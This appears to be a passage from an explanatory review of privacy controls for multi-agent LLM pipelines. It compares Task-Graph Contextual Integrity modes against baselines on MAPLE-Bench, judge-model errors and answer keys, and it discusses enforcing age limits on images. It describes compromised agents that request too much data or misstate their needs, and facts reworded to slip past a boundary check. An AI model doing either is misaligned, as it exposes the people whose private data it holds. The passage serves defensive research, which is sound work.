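In Full-Scope mode, the ward agent can't read the history it needs to plan the patient's care, because agents further along the route aren't allowed to have it. Auto-Region mode lets the ward agent read the history and then checks the messages between agents. It removes the history from the ward agent's messages to the booking agent, and the need for a specialist from the booking agent's messages to the transport agent. Each check looks only for facts that must not cross that boundary, and it blocks the whole message if it can't remove them safely. But a check might miss a fact that has been reworded, for example if the booking agent wrote "the passenger is seeing someone about a cut that won't heal". Full-Scope mode doesn't have this problem because the agents never receive the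 fact.

In the same example, two permitted disclosures can add up to a violation. Suppose the transport agent is allowed to have the patient's name for one job and the pickup address for another. If the address belongs to an addiction clinic, the two together reveal why the patient was there. A system that records what the transport agent has already received can withhold the second fact.

It is unclear how common such combinations are. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for cases in which an agent could work out a private value from messages that didn't contain it. Their software flagged 550 possible cases among 179,098 checks, and a manual review rejected all of them. In their scenarios, private data spread because agents stated it and passed it on. Wu and colleagues deliberately put revealing pairs of facts into every test case, so their results don't measure how often agents come across such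 pairs in real work.

### The MAPLE-Bench results

Wu and colleagues tested their method on MAPLE-Bench, a set of 144 invented cases from healthcare, finance, personnel work and everyday life. Each case has four agents, 30 facts in memory and five multiple-choice questions for the agents to answer. Only seven of the facts help with the questions. In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the agents and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the transfers.

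| Method | Average unauthorised disclosures per case | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 15.84 | 80.97% |
| Check only when memory releases a fact | 10.47 | 83.26% |
| Check every transfer as it happens | 6.11 | 80.69% |
| Auto-Region | 1.49 | 80.00% |
| Full-Scope | 0.62 | 77.92% |

The second row is the paper's baseline, which also accounts for what the recipient already has. Compared with it, Auto-Region cut unauthorised disclosures by 85.8% and kept 96.1% of the accuracy, while Full-Scope cut them by 94.1% and kept 93.6%. The baseline doesn't cover anything after the first transfer, so a method that checks each transfer is a stricter comparison. Compared with that method, Auto-Region cut disclosures by about 76% and Full-Scope by about 90%.

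If the judging model never made a mistake, checking every transfer would catch any forbidden one, and looking ahead would be unnecessary for privacy. The advantage of looking ahead in this test therefore probably comes from the judge's errors. Each new decision about a transfer gives the judge another chance to let the fact through, and blocking the fact at the start removes those later chances.

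The choice of judge affected how much accuracy was lost. When Claude Haiku 4.5 also did the judging, Auto-Region kept 87.6% of the baseline's accuracy and Full-Scope only 79.7%. In the main experiment, judging added more than 130,000 tokens to each run. Full-Scope used slightly more than Auto-Region because agents that didn't get a fact kept requesting more data.

Every MAPLE-Bench case includes one or two compromised agents, which can request too much data or misstate what they need. The results therefore combine deliberate misuse with the ordinary oversharing that El Yagoubi and colleagues measured, and the size of the benefit may differ when every agent is honest.

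### Fixed plans and ready-made rules

Task-Graph Contextual Integrity assumes that the plan doesn't change during the job, but many agents decide their next step only after seeing the last result. If the booking agent found no free taxi and contacted a second company, that message would not be in the original graph. The system blocks messages to agents outside the plan, which protects the patient but leaves them without a taxi until someone approves a new plan.

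All these tests also come with an answer key that states who may receive each fact. A hospital would have to write its own, and people don't always agree on what it should contain. People who reviewed the benchmark by Gupta and colleagues agreed with 80.6% of its labels about who could see a fact.

Language models can't yet fill the gaps reliably, even where the law already supplies the rule. Thornton and colleagues gave models 214 information flows from court cases about HIPAA. The most accurate configuration was right 87.8% of the time, but it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. The overall score is high mostly because 194 of the flows were lawful, and a system that allowed everything would have scored about 91%.

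The scoring has limits too. In AgentLeak, a language model found 82% of the leaks, and in most of these an agent had reworded a private fact. An expert confirmed 94 of 100 leaks flagged by the detection software, which is good evidence that most flagged leaks were real. But automated judges can do badly on harder questions. When Ma and colleagues asked a model whether readers could still infer private facts from protected text, its answers agreed with people's only slightly more often than chance.

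### Passing on the adults-only pictures

These studies test rules about private facts in text. None tests an age limit on pictures, and their methods would need several changes to enforce one.

The writing agent does no harm by sending a graphic picture to the publishing agent if no child ever sees it. AgentLeak counts every unnecessary internal transfer as a leak, but that would make little sense for this rule, which depends on who finally sees the picture. Full-Scope mode could treat the guide's readers as the final recipients and withhold the pictures if any of them might be under 18. Auto-Region mode could let the agents work with the pictures and remove them just before publication, which would also leave a version for adults.

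The check at that boundary would have to examine images, but the one in Wu and colleagues' system compares the meaning of sentences. Ma and colleagues consider pictures only as a source of text, such as an account number on a photographed invoice. An image classifier could detect gore, and the software could replace the photograph with a simple diagram.

A suitable test would send the same pictures through the same agents to adults and to 15-year-olds, and record what each person finally saw. It should include a case where one agent describes a picture in words and another generates a new picture from the description.
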